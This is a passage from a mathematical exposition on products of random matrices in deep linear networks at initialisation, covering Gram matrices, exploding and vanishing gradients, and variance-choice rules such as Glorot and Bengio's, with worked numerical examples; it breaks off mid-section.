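# Products of Random Matrices and Signal Variance in Deep Linear Networks at Initialisation

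## A deep linear network before training

A deep linear network is an artificial neural network that turns an input list of numbers into an output list by multiplying it by a series of matrices, one per layer. The entries of these matrices, called weights, are adjusted during training. Each layer of an ordinary neural network also applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry after the multiplication. Training starts from random weights, so an untrained deep linear network is a product of independent random matrices. Probability theory describes how such products behave, and practitioners' rules for choosing the size of the initial weights are based on this behaviour.

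In symbols, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write it in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, the network computes

$$f(x) = W_L W_{L-1} \cdots W_1 x.$$

The depth $L$ is the number of weight matrices. The widths $n_0, n_1, \ldots, n_L$ are the sizes of the input, the hidden layers and the output, so $W_l$ has $n_l$ rows and $n_{l-1}$ columns. The signal at layer $l$ is the vector $h_l = W_l h_{l-1}$, starting from $h_0 = x$.

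The product of all the weight matrices is the end-to-end matrix $P = W_L \cdots W_1$, and the output is $Px$. We write $P_l$ for the product of the first $l$ matrices. $P$ can have far fewer entries than the weight matrices combined. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, trained deep linear networks to recognise handwritten digits, with hidden layers 1,000 wide and up to 99 weight matrices. The deepest network had nearly 100 million weights, but its end-to-end matrix, which maps 784 pixels to ten digits, has 7,840 entries.

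Adding layers can even reduce the range of linear maps a network can represent. Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, give the extreme case of a hidden layer with a single unit. This layer reduces the input to one number, so every output is a multiple of one fixed vector.

At initialisation, each entry of $W_l$ is drawn independently from a distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma_l^2$, the entry variance. The weights are random because, if they all started equal, the units in a hidden layer would receive the same updates and keep acting as a single unit. Even when the entries of each weight matrix are Gaussian, the entries of the matrices' product are not. For example, if $w_1$ and $w_2$ are independent standard Gaussian numbers, their product $w_2 w_1$ also has variance 1, but the average of its fourth power is 9, compared with 3 for a standard Gaussian.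 Values very close to zero and values very far from it are both more common in the product than in a standard Gaussian.

The depth at which infinite-width predictions begin to fail also depends on whether the layers are independent. A recurrent network applies the same matrix at every step, and Seleznova (2026), in *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?*, proved for complex Gaussian matrices of width $n$ that these predictions begin to fail after roughly $\sqrt{n}$ steps. With an independent matrix at each layer, they begin to fail at a depth of order $n$. For a width of 10,000, these depths are about a hundred steps and about ten thousand layers.

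### The Gram matrix and the singular values

Most of what follows concerns lengths and angles, and for these one needs only the Gram matrix $P^T P$. The squared length of an output is $(Px)^T(Px) = x^T P^T P x$, and the inner product of two outputs is $x^T P^T P z$. Take a network with two layers of width 2:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad P=W_2W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\quad P^TP=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\6&8\end{pmatrix}.$$

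The diagonal entries of the Gram matrix, 5 and 8, are the squared lengths of the columns of $P$, and the off-diagonal entry 6 is their inner product. The input $x = (1,1)$ produces the output $(4,3)$, which has length 5. Its squared length can also be computed from the Gram matrix as $5+6+6+8 = 25$. The input $z = (1,-1)$ is as long as $x$, but its output $(0,-1)$ has length 1. The same calculation for $z$ gives a squared length of $5-6-6+8 = 1$.

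Angles change as well. The two inputs are perpendicular, but their outputs have inner product $-3$ and are about 127 degrees apart. The Gram matrix $P^T P$ does not determine the overall orientation of the outputs, because rotating every output by the same amount changes $P$ but not $P^T P$.

The same matrix turns the circle of inputs of length 1 into an ellipse. The half-lengths of the ellipse's axes, about 3.56 and 0.56 here, are the singular values of $P$, the factors by which it stretches its principal directions. Their squares, 12.68 and 0.32, are the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix. For any input $u$ of length 1,

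$$\|Pu\|^2 = \sum_j s_j^2\,(u\cdot v_j)^2,$$

where the $s_j$ are the singular values and the $v_j$ are perpendicular unit vectors along the principal directions. Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, use this formula to connect the length of one output with the whole set of singular values. For a square matrix the coefficients $(u\cdot v_j)^2$ sum to 1, so the squared output length is a weighted average of the squared singular values.

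Hanin (2018) recalls a related identity in *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?* The squared output lengths add up to the same total for every full set of perpendicular unit inputs. In the example, the coordinate directions give $5+8$ and the diagonal directions give $12.5+0.5$, both 13. The average squared stretch is therefore 6.5, which is not close to either 12.68 or 0.32.

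When the weight matrices have independent zero-mean entries, the average Gram matrix is a multiple of the identity, but a single network's Gram matrix need not be. A network can therefore preserve length on average and still be far from an isometry, a map that preserves all lengths and whose Gram matrix is the identity.

If several inputs form the columns of a matrix $X$, the inner products of all the outputs form the matrix $X^T P^T P X$. In *Geometric Dyson Brownian Motions and the Free Log-Normal Limit*, Li, de Dios Pont and colleagues (2026) study the eigenvalues of this matrix, divided by the width, for Gaussian weights. Their interest is partly practical, because these eigenvalues enter directly into the prediction error when one keeps the random layers fixed and fits only a final output layer.

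### The backward signal

Training needs a second signal, which runs backward from the network's output to its input. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, a single number that measures the network's error. This requires knowing how the loss responds to a change at each layer.

Write $g_l$ for the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of $h_l$. A small change $e$ in $h_{l-1}$ changes $h_l$ by $W_l e$. The loss then changes by $g_l \cdot (W_l e)$, which equals $(W_l^T g_l)\cdot e$. So

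$$g_{l-1} = W_l^T g_l, \qquad g_0 = W_1^T W_2^T\cdots W_L^T\, g_L = P^T g_L.$$

The backward signal passes through the same matrices, transposed and in reverse order. Its squared length at the input is $g_L^T P P^T g_L$. In the example

$$PP^T=\begin{pmatrix}8&6\\6&5\end{pmatrix},$$

which again has eigenvalues 12.68 and 0.32. In general the nonzero eigenvalues of $PP^T$ and $P^TP$ coincide, so a single set of singular values governs both directions.

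The probability theory also applies to the backward product, because the transpose of a matrix with independent zero-mean entries of equal variance is another such matrix. A theorem about the forward product therefore becomes one about the backward product once the widths are swapped. Seleznova found the same symmetry in the recurrent case, where the average squared size of the gradient follows exactly the same law as the forward signal.

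The update for a weight matrix in the middle of the network combines the forward signal from the layers below with the backward signal from the layers above. Deng, Goyal and colleagues (2026) use this structure in *How Does Orthogonalization Adapt to the Neural Network Hessian Structure?* to analyse Muon, a training method that evens out the singular values of each update. They calculate the average statistics of the gradients at random initialisation, with deep linear networks as one of four test cases.

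### Exploding and vanishing signals

Suppose every layer has width 1. The matrices are then numbers, and the network is $y = w_L\cdots w_1 x$. If every weight is 1.1, 100 layers multiply the signal by $1.1^{100}$, about 13,800. If every weight is 0.9, they multiply it by $0.9^{100}$, about 0.00003, which is smaller by a factor of about 500 million.

The deeper the network, the closer the factor per layer must be to 1. Factors of 1.01 and 0.99 compound to 2.7 and 0.37 after 100 layers, which is harmless, but to about 21,000 and 0.00004 after 1,000 layers. To keep the signal within a fixed range across $L$ layers, the factor must differ from 1 by at most order $1/L$.

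The same arithmetic applies to the backward signal, where it directly harms training. As Hanin explains, a step of gradient descent multiplies the derivative of the loss by a chosen step size. When the derivative is almost zero, the weight hardly moves, and when it is huge, the step overshoots. No single step size suits a network with both kinds of weight. Hanin credits Sepp Hochreiter with the first study of the problem, in 1991. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) cites a 1994 paper by Bengio and others for the detailed account of vanishing and exploding gradients in recurrent networks.

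In a nonlinear network, the backward signal is also multiplied at each layer by the slope of the nonlinear function. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped function once in common use, that slope is never more than 1/4. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives a ten-layer example in which the slopes multiply the signal by $(1/4)^{10}$, about one millionth. In a linear network the slope is always 1, so any growth or decay comes from the weight matrices alone.

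The problem persists in current architectures. Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, calculated how gradients grow across the layers of transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. The growth follows a power of the depth when the network rescales the signal before each block, as is usual. Replacing that step with a tanh-like function makes the growth much faster, a stretched exponential.

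Unlike a product of single numbers, a product of matrices depends on how the directions stretched by one layer line up with those stretched by the next. Suppose every layer multiplies the first coordinate by 1.1 and the second by 0.9. After 100 layers, the signal has exploded in the first coordinate and vanished in the second. Now suppose every second layer swaps the two factors. Each pair of layers then multiplies both coordinates by 0.99, so after 100 layers each coordinate is about 0.61 times its original value. The individual layers have the same singular values in both networks, and only the alignment between layers differs. With random matrices, that alignment is itself random.

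### Why study networks that compute only linear maps?

A deep linear network can represent only what a single matrix can, so it is unsuitable for tasks such as speech recognition. Its training is still difficult and interesting, because the output is linear in $x$ but not in the weights, which multiply one another.

The loss of a deep linear network can be non-convex even with only two weights. Let the network be $w_2 w_1 x$, let the correct map be multiplication by 1, and let the loss be $\tfrac12(1-w_2w_1)^2$. The loss is zero at $(w_1, w_2) = (1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, but it is $\tfrac12$ at their midpoint, $(0,0)$. With a single linear layer and a squared loss, the midpoint of two zero-loss solutions also has zero loss.

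The derivative with respect to $w_1$ is $-(1-w_2w_1)w_2$, so how fast one weight learns depends on the other. In a chain of ten weights, all starting at 0.5, the derivative for each contains the product of the other nine, about 0.002, so the weights barely change at first. Saxe and colleagues found this pattern in full networks, where the error stays on long plateaus and then drops suddenly. They also showed that, with one hidden layer, uncorrelated inputs and small, suitably aligned starting weights, the time needed to learn each component of the task is inversely proportional to that component's strength.

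*Compressive Sensing* (2026) stresses that full matrices add a complication, because the order of multiplication matters and the principal directions move during training along with the singular values. Simon and colleagues list several other behaviours of practical networks that also occur in linear ones, including a strong dependence on the starting weights. They compare the model to the harmonic oscillator in physics, which is simple enough to solve but still helps physicists understand harder systems. The comparison seems fair, although no result about linear networks explains how a network comes to represent a nonlinear function.

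The case for the model is stronger at initialisation, where its link to nonlinear networks can be exact. ReLU, a very common nonlinear function, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so its slope is either 1 or 0. Hanin and Nica proved that, for weights with a continuous distribution symmetric about zero, the matrix of derivatives of a random ReLU network has the same distribution of singular values as a product of random matrices in which each row is independently set to zero with probability 1/2. Without this random zeroing, the product is a deep linear network.

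Deep linear networks are also among the few models of deep learning that can be solved exactly. For Gaussian weights and a single input, Roberts and Yaida derive layer-by-layer formulas with exact solutions at any width and depth.

### Average, departure and typical value

For every kind of random network, we want to know the average signal size or Gram matrix, how far one random draw departs from that average, and the typical value, which a single network is likely to be near.

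These questions can have very different answers. Suppose that each layer multiplies the signal's length by either 1.1 or 0.9, with equal probability and independently of the other layers. The average factor is 1, so the average length stays at its initial value after any number of layers, neither exploding nor vanishing.

The signal length in a single draw can differ from the mean. The usual measure of this spread is the relative variance, which is the variance divided by the square of the mean. The average squared factor per layer is $(1.21+0.81)/2 = 1.01$, so the relative variance of the length after 100 layers is $1.01^{100}-1$, or about 1.7. The typical length is the exponential of the average logarithm of the length. It equals the length after 50 growing and 50 shrinking layers, which is $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.61. The signal ends up longer than it started in only about three draws in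 ten.

| Layers | Average length | Relative variance | Typical length | Draws that end longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.7 | 0.61 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 1 | about 21,000 | 0.0066 | 5% |

After 1,000 layers, the average over random initialisations is still 1, but only because a few of them produce enormous values. The signal in any single network has almost certainly shrunk.

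## Independent zero-mean entries: the average Gram matrix

For a deep linear network with independent zero-mean weights, the average Gram matrix has a simple exact formula at any width and depth. The proof takes a few lines and uses only the means, variances and covariances of the weights.

### One layer

Let $W$ be a random matrix whose entries have mean zero and the same variance $s$. Suppose also that they are uncorrelated, so that the product of two different entries averages to zero. Let $A$ be any fixed square matrix with as many rows as $W$. Then

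$$E[W^T A W] = s\,\mathrm{tr}(A)\, I,$$

where $E$ denotes the average over draws of $W$ and the trace $\mathrm{tr}(A)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $A$.

To prove this, write out the entry in row $i$ and column $j$:

$$(W^TAW)_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} W_{ai}\,A_{ab}\,W_{bj}.$$

The average of $W_{ai}W_{bj}$ is $s$ when $a=b$ and $i=j$, because both factors are then the same entry of $W$, and zero otherwise. So every term averages to zero when $i \neq j$. When $i=j$, only the terms with $a=b$ remain, and their averages add up to $s\,\mathrm{tr}(A)$.

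The off-diagonal entries of $A$ do not affect the result. The Gram matrix with rows $(5,6)$ and $(6,8)$ from the earlier example has trace 13, and so does the matrix with 13 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, which maps the second coordinate direction to zero. With a random layer $W$ in front, both give the same average, $13s\,I$.

If $A$ is the identity, the lemma becomes $E[W^TW] = ns\,I$, where $n$ is the number of rows of $W$. Each column has $n$ entries, and each entry adds $s$ to the column's average squared length.

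In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) use averages of this kind to study how noise affects trained two-layer linear networks. They also assume only that the entries are independent, with mean zero and a common variance.

### The whole product

The Gram matrix of the first $l$ layers is $P_l^TP_l = P_{l-1}^T\,(W_l^TW_l)\,P_{l-1}$. Hold the first $l-1$ matrices fixed and average over $W_l$. Because $W_l$ is independent of them, the middle factor averages to $n_l\sigma_l^2\,I$ whatever their values. Averaging over the other matrices then gives

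$$E[P_l^TP_l] = n_l\sigma_l^2\;E[P_{l-1}^TP_{l-1}].$$

Repeating the step down to the first layer gives the central result:

$$E[P_l^TP_l] = \beta_l\, I,\qquad \beta_l = \prod_{k=1}^{l} n_k\sigma_k^2.$$

This is Theorem 10 of Hacohen and Weinshall (2022), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*. The theorem also contains a mirror result for products taken from the output side. Let $M_l = W_L\cdots W_{l+1}$ be the product of the matrices above layer $l$. Transposing a matrix swaps its rows and columns, so $n_{k-1}$ takes the place of $n_k$:

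$$E[M_lM_l^T] = \alpha_l\, I,\qquad \alpha_l = \prod_{k=l+1}^{L} n_{k-1}\sigma_k^2.$$

The backward signal at layer $l$ is $g_l = M_l^Tg_L$, so its average squared length is $\alpha_l\|g_L\|^2$ if $g_L$ does not depend on the weights. During training, $g_L$ does depend on the weights, because the derivative of the loss depends on the network's output. Sussillo and Abbott (2014), in *Random Walk Initialization for Training Very Deep Feedforward Networks*, avoided this problem by analysing random backward vectors unrelated to the weights, then tested the resulting scaling on networks trained on handwritten digits and speech.

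In a network with widths 784, 1,000, 1,000 and 10, and an entry variance of 1/1,000 in every layer, the forward factors $n_k\sigma_k^2$ are 1, 1 and 0.01, so $\beta_3 = 0.01$. The backward factors $n_{k-1}\sigma_k^2$, from the first layer to the last, are 0.784, 1 and 1, so $\alpha_0 = 0.784$. On average, the squared length of the forward signal falls to 1% of its initial value, while that of the backward signal falls to about 78%. When the two widths of a layer differ, no entry variance makes both factors equal to 1.

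The two results are consistent. $P^TP$ and $PP^T$ have the same trace, the sum of the squared entries of $P$, and both formulas give the same average trace, $784\times 0.01 = 7.84$ for the forward formula and $10\times 0.784 = 7.84$ for the backward one.

Hacohen and Weinshall also prove the theorem by induction, but they split off the first matrix instead of the last. They write $P_l = UV$ with $V = W_1$ and $U = W_l\cdots W_2$, so that

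$$(P_l^TP_l)_{ij} = \sum_{\nu,\rho} V_{\nu i}V_{\rho j}\,(U^TU)_{\nu\rho}.$$

Since $U$ and $V$ are independent, we can average the two parts separately. For $i\neq j$, the average of $V_{\nu i}V_{\rho j}$ is zero. For $i=j$, only the terms with $\nu=\rho$ survive, and they sum to $n_1\sigma_1^2$ times a diagonal entry of $E[U^TU]$. The induction hypothesis gives that entry, since $U$ is a product of one fewer matrix.

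This route needs the lemma for a general matrix $A = U^TU$, while splitting off the last matrix needs only $A = I$. Unlike the shorter proof, however, it shows that the first layer alone makes the average Gram matrix a multiple of the identity, because the off-diagonal entries vanish without the induction hypothesis. If all the later weights are fixed at any values, even trained ones, averaging over $W_1$ alone gives $\sigma_1^2\,\mathrm{tr}(U^TU)\,I$. The later layers affect only the size of the factor, so the average is the same in every input direction. Similarly, a random last layer alone makes the average of $PP^T$ a multiple of the identity.

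### Entries, paths and inner products

The same method gives the mean and variance of each entry of the end-to-end matrix. The entry is

$$P_{ij} = \sum_k (W_L)_{ik}\,(P_{L-1})_{kj}.$$

Its mean is zero, because $W_L$ has zero-mean entries and is independent of $P_{L-1}$. When we square the sum and average, the cross terms vanish. What remains is $\sigma_L^2$ times the average squared length of column $j$ of $P_{L-1}$, which is $\beta_{L-1}$. Therefore

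$$\mathrm{Var}(P_{ij}) = \sigma_L^2\,\beta_{L-1} = \frac{\beta_L}{n_L}.$$

This is Lemma 18 of Hacohen and Weinshall. The lemma gives only an upper bound on the variance, of order one over the width under their choice of entry variances, and the exact formula appears in the proof.

The formula also follows from counting paths. The entry $P_{ij}$ is a sum over the $n_1n_2\cdots n_{L-1}$ paths from input $j$ to output $i$ that pass through one unit in each hidden layer. Each path contributes the product of the $L$ weights along it, which has variance $\sigma_1^2\cdots\sigma_L^2$. Two different paths use different weights in at least one layer, so their contributions are uncorrelated and the variances add. In the example there are a million paths, each with variance $10^{-9}$, so their sum has variance $0.001$, which equals $\beta_3/n_3 = 0.01/10$.

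Different entries of $P$ are also uncorrelated, so $P$ satisfies the conditions of the one-layer lemma. Its entries have the same means and covariances as those of a single random layer with entry variance $\beta_L/n_L$.

But the entries of $P$ are not independent. Suppose the network has one hidden layer with a single unit. Then $P_{ij} = u_iv_j$, where $v_j$ is the weight from input $j$ and $u_i$ is the weight to output $i$. The entries are uncorrelated, yet $P_{11}P_{22} = P_{12}P_{21}$ in every draw.

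For two fixed inputs $x$ and $z$, the average Gram matrix gives

$$E[(Px)\cdot(Pz)] = x^T\,E[P^TP]\,z = \beta_L\; x\cdot z.$$

For a data set whose inputs are the columns of $X$, this becomes $E[X^TP^TPX] = \beta_L\,X^TX$. On average, the network multiplies every inner product in the data set by $\beta_L$, and therefore every squared length and squared distance. If $x\cdot x = 4$, $z\cdot z = 9$ and $x\cdot z = 3$, then with $\beta_L = 0.01$ the average values at the output are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.03.

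The cosine of the angle between $x$ and $z$ is $3/(2\times 3) = 0.5$, and the three output averages also give $0.03/(0.2\times 0.3) = 0.5$. This does not mean that the network preserves angles on average, because the cosine in a single network is an inner product divided by two lengths, and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages.

### Testing the assumptions

The average Gram matrix is the same for every weight distribution with mean zero and finite variance $s$. The weights can be Gaussian or uniform, or they can take only the values $\sqrt{s}$ and $-\sqrt{s}$. They can even be zero 99% of the time and $\pm 10\sqrt{s}$ otherwise.

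Before the theorem, Hacohen and Weinshall state stronger conditions. They require the weights to have a bounded range and a bounded kurtosis, which is the average fourth power divided by the square of the variance. The proof of Theorem 10 uses neither condition, so it also covers Gaussian weights, even though their unbounded range violates the first. They use the kurtosis only later, to bound the variance of the Gram matrix.

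The entries within one layer's matrix need only be uncorrelated, not independent. For example, the lemma applies to a uniformly random orthogonal matrix, whose entries are uncorrelated but depend strongly on one another because its columns must be perpendicular.

**Equal variances.** If the weights leaving one input coordinate have twice the variance of the others, the average Gram matrix remains diagonal, but its entry for that coordinate is twice as large. Doubling the variance of one hidden unit's outgoing weights instead would change only the overall factor, because the first layer scales all input directions equally on average.

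**Zero mean.** Give every entry of an $n\times n$ matrix the mean $m$ and leave the variance at $s$. The average of $W_{ai}W_{aj}$ is then $m^2$ for $i\ne j$ and $s+m^2$ for $i=j$. Summing over the $n$ rows gives

$$E[W^TW] = ns\,I + nm^2 J,$$

where every entry of $J$ is 1. The extra term has rank one. It multiplies a vector with equal entries by $n\cdot nm^2$ and sends every vector whose entries sum to zero to zero. In the equal-entries direction, the average squared signal therefore grows by a factor of $ns+n^2m^2$ instead of $ns$.

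For $n=100$, $s=1/100$ and $m=0.01$, the mean is only a tenth of the standard deviation, but it doubles the factor in that direction from 1 to 2. This mean is too large to arise by chance, since the average of 10,000 zero-mean weights with this variance is typically about 0.001 in magnitude.

The effect compounds with depth if every layer has this mean. The average Gram matrix then has the form $aI + bJ$, and each further layer replaces $(a,b)$ with $(a+b,\;0.01a+b)$. After ten layers, the average squared signal grows by a factor of about 12.7 in the equal-entries direction and about 1.5 in the directions perpendicular to it. After 100 layers, the factors are about 76,000 and 6,900.

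### Layers that share weights

The remaining assumption is that different layers are independent. In a network of width 1 with Gaussian weights of variance 1, two independent layers give $E[w_2^2w_1^2] = 1$, while sharing one weight between both layers gives $E[w^4] = 3$.

The excess is much smaller in wide matrices. Let $W$ be an $n\times n$ matrix of independent Gaussian entries with mean zero and variance $1/n$, and let $P = W^2$. An off-diagonal entry $P_{ac} = \sum_b W_{ab}W_{bc}$ is a sum of $n$ uncorrelated products, each with variance $1/n^2$. Its average square is therefore $1/n$, as it would be for a product of two independent matrices.

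A diagonal entry differs in one term:

$$P_{aa} = W_{aa}^2 + \sum_{b\neq a} W_{ab}W_{ba}.$$

With independent matrices, the average square of the first term would be $1/n^2$. Here it is the average of $W_{aa}^4$, which is $3/n^2$ for a Gaussian entry. The excess of $2/n^2$ carries over to the average squared length of each column, so

$$E[(W^2)^TW^2] = \left(1+\frac{2}{n^2}\right) I.$$

At width 100 the factor is 1.0002. The factor now depends on the shape of the entries' distribution, because its excess over 1 comes from the fourth power $W_{aa}^4$. If the entries are $\pm1/\sqrt n$ with equal probability, $W_{aa}^4$ is always $1/n^2$ and the factor is exactly 1.

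Other kinds of sharing have a larger effect. Some autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input, use the transpose of the first matrix as the second, so that $P = W^TW$. With the same Gaussian weights, the average square is $1+2/n$ for a diagonal entry of $P$ and $1/n$ for each of the $n-1$ off-diagonal entries in its column. The average squares in a column therefore add up to $2+1/n$, which approaches 2 as the layers get wider, compared with 1 for two independent matrices.

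Recurrent networks involve higher powers of a single matrix, and the standard tool for averaging these is Wick's theorem. It gives the average of a product of zero-mean Gaussian entries as a sum over all ways of pairing the entries, where each term is the product of the pairs' covariances. *Mixed Moments for the Product of Ginibre Matrices* (2020) writes out a small case with two pairings for Ginibre matrices, which are square matrices of independent Gaussian entries.

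For $W^2$ there are three pairings. One matches each factor with its counterpart in the other copy of the product and contributes 1. The other two require all the indices to be equal and contribute $1/n^2$ each, so the factor is again $1+2/n^2$. With complex Gaussian entries, one of these two drops out because an entry can pair only with a complex conjugate, and the factor becomes $1+1/n^2$.

For complex entries with average squared modulus $1/n$, Seleznova derived the exact factor for $W^k$ at every $k$. It depends on two products of $k+1$ terms each,

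$$R_+ = \Big(1+\tfrac1n\Big)\Big(1+\tfrac2n\Big)\cdots\Big(1+\tfrac{k+1}{n}\Big),\qquad R_- = \Big(1-\tfrac1n\Big)\Big(1-\tfrac2n\Big)\cdots\Big(1-\tfrac{k+1}{n}\Big),$$

and equals

$$\frac{n\,(R_+-R_-)}{(k+1)(k+2)}.$$

At width 10,000, the factor is about 1.04 after 100 steps, 1.8 after 200, 10 after 300 and 180 after 400. With independent matrices of the same variance, it would be exactly 1 at every depth. Seleznova also proved that the factor for real Gaussian weights is at least as large as for complex ones.

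Sussillo and Abbott explain the contrast through eigenvalues. A recurrent network repeatedly multiplies the backward signal by similar matrices, so the signal grows or decays exponentially depending on whether the largest eigenvalues exceed 1 in modulus. They set aside matrices whose eigenvectors are far from perpendicular, for which eigenvalues predict short-term behaviour poorly. An ordinary feedforward network applies a new random matrix at each layer, so no direction is amplified repeatedly. With the right scaling, the logarithm of the signal's length then follows a random walk with no drift.

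For a square Gaussian matrix with entry variance $1/n$, the largest eigenvalue modulus tends to 1 from above as the width grows. Bar, Seleznova and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Glorot Initialization for Long-Range Linear Recurrences*, identified this small excess as the reason the usual variance fails on long sequences. By their formula, the largest modulus averages about 1.01 for a complex matrix of width 10,000. They proposed reducing the variance just enough to bring the largest modulus below 1 in about 86% of draws. For real weights at width 10,000, this reduces the variance by just over 2%.

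Bar and colleagues then trained linear recurrent networks on three tasks with sequences thousands of steps long. They compared the usual variance of $1/n$ with their reduced variance and with $1/(2n)$.

| Task | Variance $1/n$ | Slightly reduced | Halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images read as a sequence | failed to train | 81.5% | 76.4% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | failed to train | 87.6% | 88.7% |
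| Nested arithmetic | failed to train | 47.5% | 46.2% |

The usual variance clearly fails. The evidence for the exact correction is weaker, because halving the variance did slightly better on film reviews and almost as well on arithmetic. Halving makes the signal decay by roughly 30% per step, so a long memory at the start of training may not help on these two tasks.

An average factor of 180 could still come from a few extreme matrices. Seleznova and Dörnemann (2026), in *Large Powers of Ginibre Matrices*, examined this possibility for complex Gaussian weights. They studied the average squared singular value of $W^k$ in a single draw. The mean of this average over draws is the factor above, and it equals the mean of $|\mathrm{tr}(W^{k+1})|^2/(k+1)$, which depends only on the eigenvalues of $W$. They proved upper and lower bounds on the higher moments of this average in terms of the same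 trace.

The mean begins to grow at about $\sqrt n$ steps, but they found that the relative variance stays small until a depth of order $\sqrt{n\log n}$. Between these depths, the growth is typical of individual matrices and does not depend on rare draws.

The gap between these two depths is narrow at practical widths. For $n = 10{,}000$, the leading terms of their formula put the second threshold near 190 steps, where the mean is only about 1.6. After 300 or 400 steps, which is past this threshold, the mean is much larger and rare draws contribute heavily to it.

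### An average over networks

Theorem 10 describes an average over many random networks, whereas training starts from a single network. Hacohen and Weinshall show that, for a fixed number of layers, the Gram matrix of a single network approaches its average as the hidden layers become wider. When the layers are narrow or numerous, the matrix can be very different from its average.

Take square layers of width 2 with entries $\pm1/\sqrt2$, each sign having probability 1/2. Here $n\sigma^2 = 1$, so the average Gram matrix is the identity at every depth. But each layer can only be one of two types, with equal probability. If its columns are perpendicular, it is an isometry. If they are parallel, its Gram matrix is

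$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{or}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and it sends one direction to zero. These two matrices are equally likely, so their off-diagonal entries cancel in the average.

The product of ten such layers is an isometry only if all ten are, which happens in one draw out of 1,024. The network sends the input $(1,0)$ to exactly zero in about 80% of draws. The average squared length of the output is still 1, because it averages about 5 in the remaining 20%. A single layer of the same kind always preserves the length of this input. Yet the entries of the ten-layer product have the same means and covariances as those of the single layer, so means and covariances alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

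## Layers of unequal width: choosing the entry variance

The factors $n_l\sigma_l^2$ determine the average size of the signal at every layer, so the entry variances can be chosen to hold that size constant. Practitioners usually measure size by the mean square per coordinate, which is the squared length divided by the number of coordinates, rather than the squared length. The usual nonlinear functions act on one coordinate at a time and work best on inputs of about size 1. A signal with 1,000 coordinates of that size has squared length of about 1,000, while one with ten has squared length of about 10, so the squared length must change with the width to keep the coordinates at that size.

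### Fan-in and fan-out

Layer $l$ takes in $n_{l-1}$ numbers and puts out $n_l$. Engineers call these two widths the layer's fan-in and fan-out. Dividing the average squared lengths by these widths gives

$$\frac{E\|h_l\|^2}{n_l} = n_{l-1}\sigma_l^2\;\frac{E\|h_{l-1}\|^2}{n_{l-1}},\qquad \frac{E\|g_{l-1}\|^2}{n_{l-1}} = n_l\sigma_l^2\;\frac{E\|g_l\|^2}{n_l}.$$

Each forward coordinate is a sum of $n_{l-1}$ products of a weight and a signal, and each backward coordinate is a sum of $n_l$ such products. The forward mean square per coordinate therefore stays constant if $\sigma_l^2 = 1/n_{l-1}$ (the fan-in rule), and the backward mean square stays constant if $\sigma_l^2 = 1/n_l$ (the fan-out rule). The two rules agree only when the layer's input and output widths are equal.

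Only two different factors appear here. The factor $n_{l-1}\sigma_l^2$ multiplies both the forward mean square per coordinate and the backward squared length, so the fan-in rule keeps both constant. Likewise, the fan-out rule keeps the forward squared length and the backward mean square per coordinate constant.

Take a network with widths 784, 100, 1,000, 100 and 10. Under the fan-in rule, its four layers multiply the squared length of the forward signal by

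$$\frac{100}{784}\cdot\frac{1000}{100}\cdot\frac{100}{1000}\cdot\frac{10}{100} = \frac{10}{784}\approx 0.0128.$$

Each hidden width appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they all cancel from the product. The squared length falls only because the output has 10 coordinates and the input has 784. Under the fan-out rule, the forward squared length stays the same, but the backward squared length grows by a factor of $784/10 = 78.4$.

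### Glorot and Bengio's compromise

Before 2010, a common heuristic was to draw each weight uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{n_{l-1}}$ and $1/\sqrt{n_{l-1}}$. A uniform distribution between $-a$ and $a$ has variance $a^2/3$, so this heuristic gives $\sigma_l^2 = 1/(3n_{l-1})$, a third of the value that keeps the forward signal's variance constant. Glorot and Bengio (2010) identified the missing factor of 3 in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*. Their work builds on an observation they credit to a 2009 thesis by Bradley, that the backward signal shrinks as it travels towards the input in newly initialised networks with linear layers.

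Their own networks used functions such as tanh, which is close to the identity for small inputs. They therefore did the calculation for a linear network, obtained the fan-in and fan-out conditions, and proposed a compromise that uses the average of the two widths:

$$\sigma_l^2 = \frac{2}{n_{l-1}+n_l}.$$

In practice they drew the weights uniformly between $\pm\sqrt{6/(n_{l-1}+n_l)}$, which has this variance.

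The linear approximation was good at initialisation. A wide square layer with entry variance $1/n$ has an average singular value of $8/(3\pi)\approx 0.85$, even though its average squared singular value is 1. With entry variance $1/(3n)$, the average singular value is 0.49. Glorot and Bengio measured about 0.8 and 0.5 respectively in their tanh networks.

They then trained networks with five hidden layers of 1,000 units each on four image data sets. For tanh networks, the new variance cut the test error from 27.2% to 15.6% on synthetic pictures of shapes, and from 55.9% to 52.9% on small photographs. The gains were smaller with softsign, which flattens out more gradually than tanh, and its error on handwritten digits rose slightly, from 1.64% to 1.72%.

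These results support the correction by a factor of three, but they provide little evidence about the compromise. All the hidden layers were 1,000 wide, so the fan-in rule, the fan-out rule and the average of the two give the same variance for every matrix except the first and last. Glorot and Bengio report the same gains when the widths grew or shrank from layer to layer, but they give no figures, and the comparison was still with the old heuristic.

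### The ratio that no variance can change

In the five-width example, Glorot and Bengio's rule gives these factors on the squared lengths:

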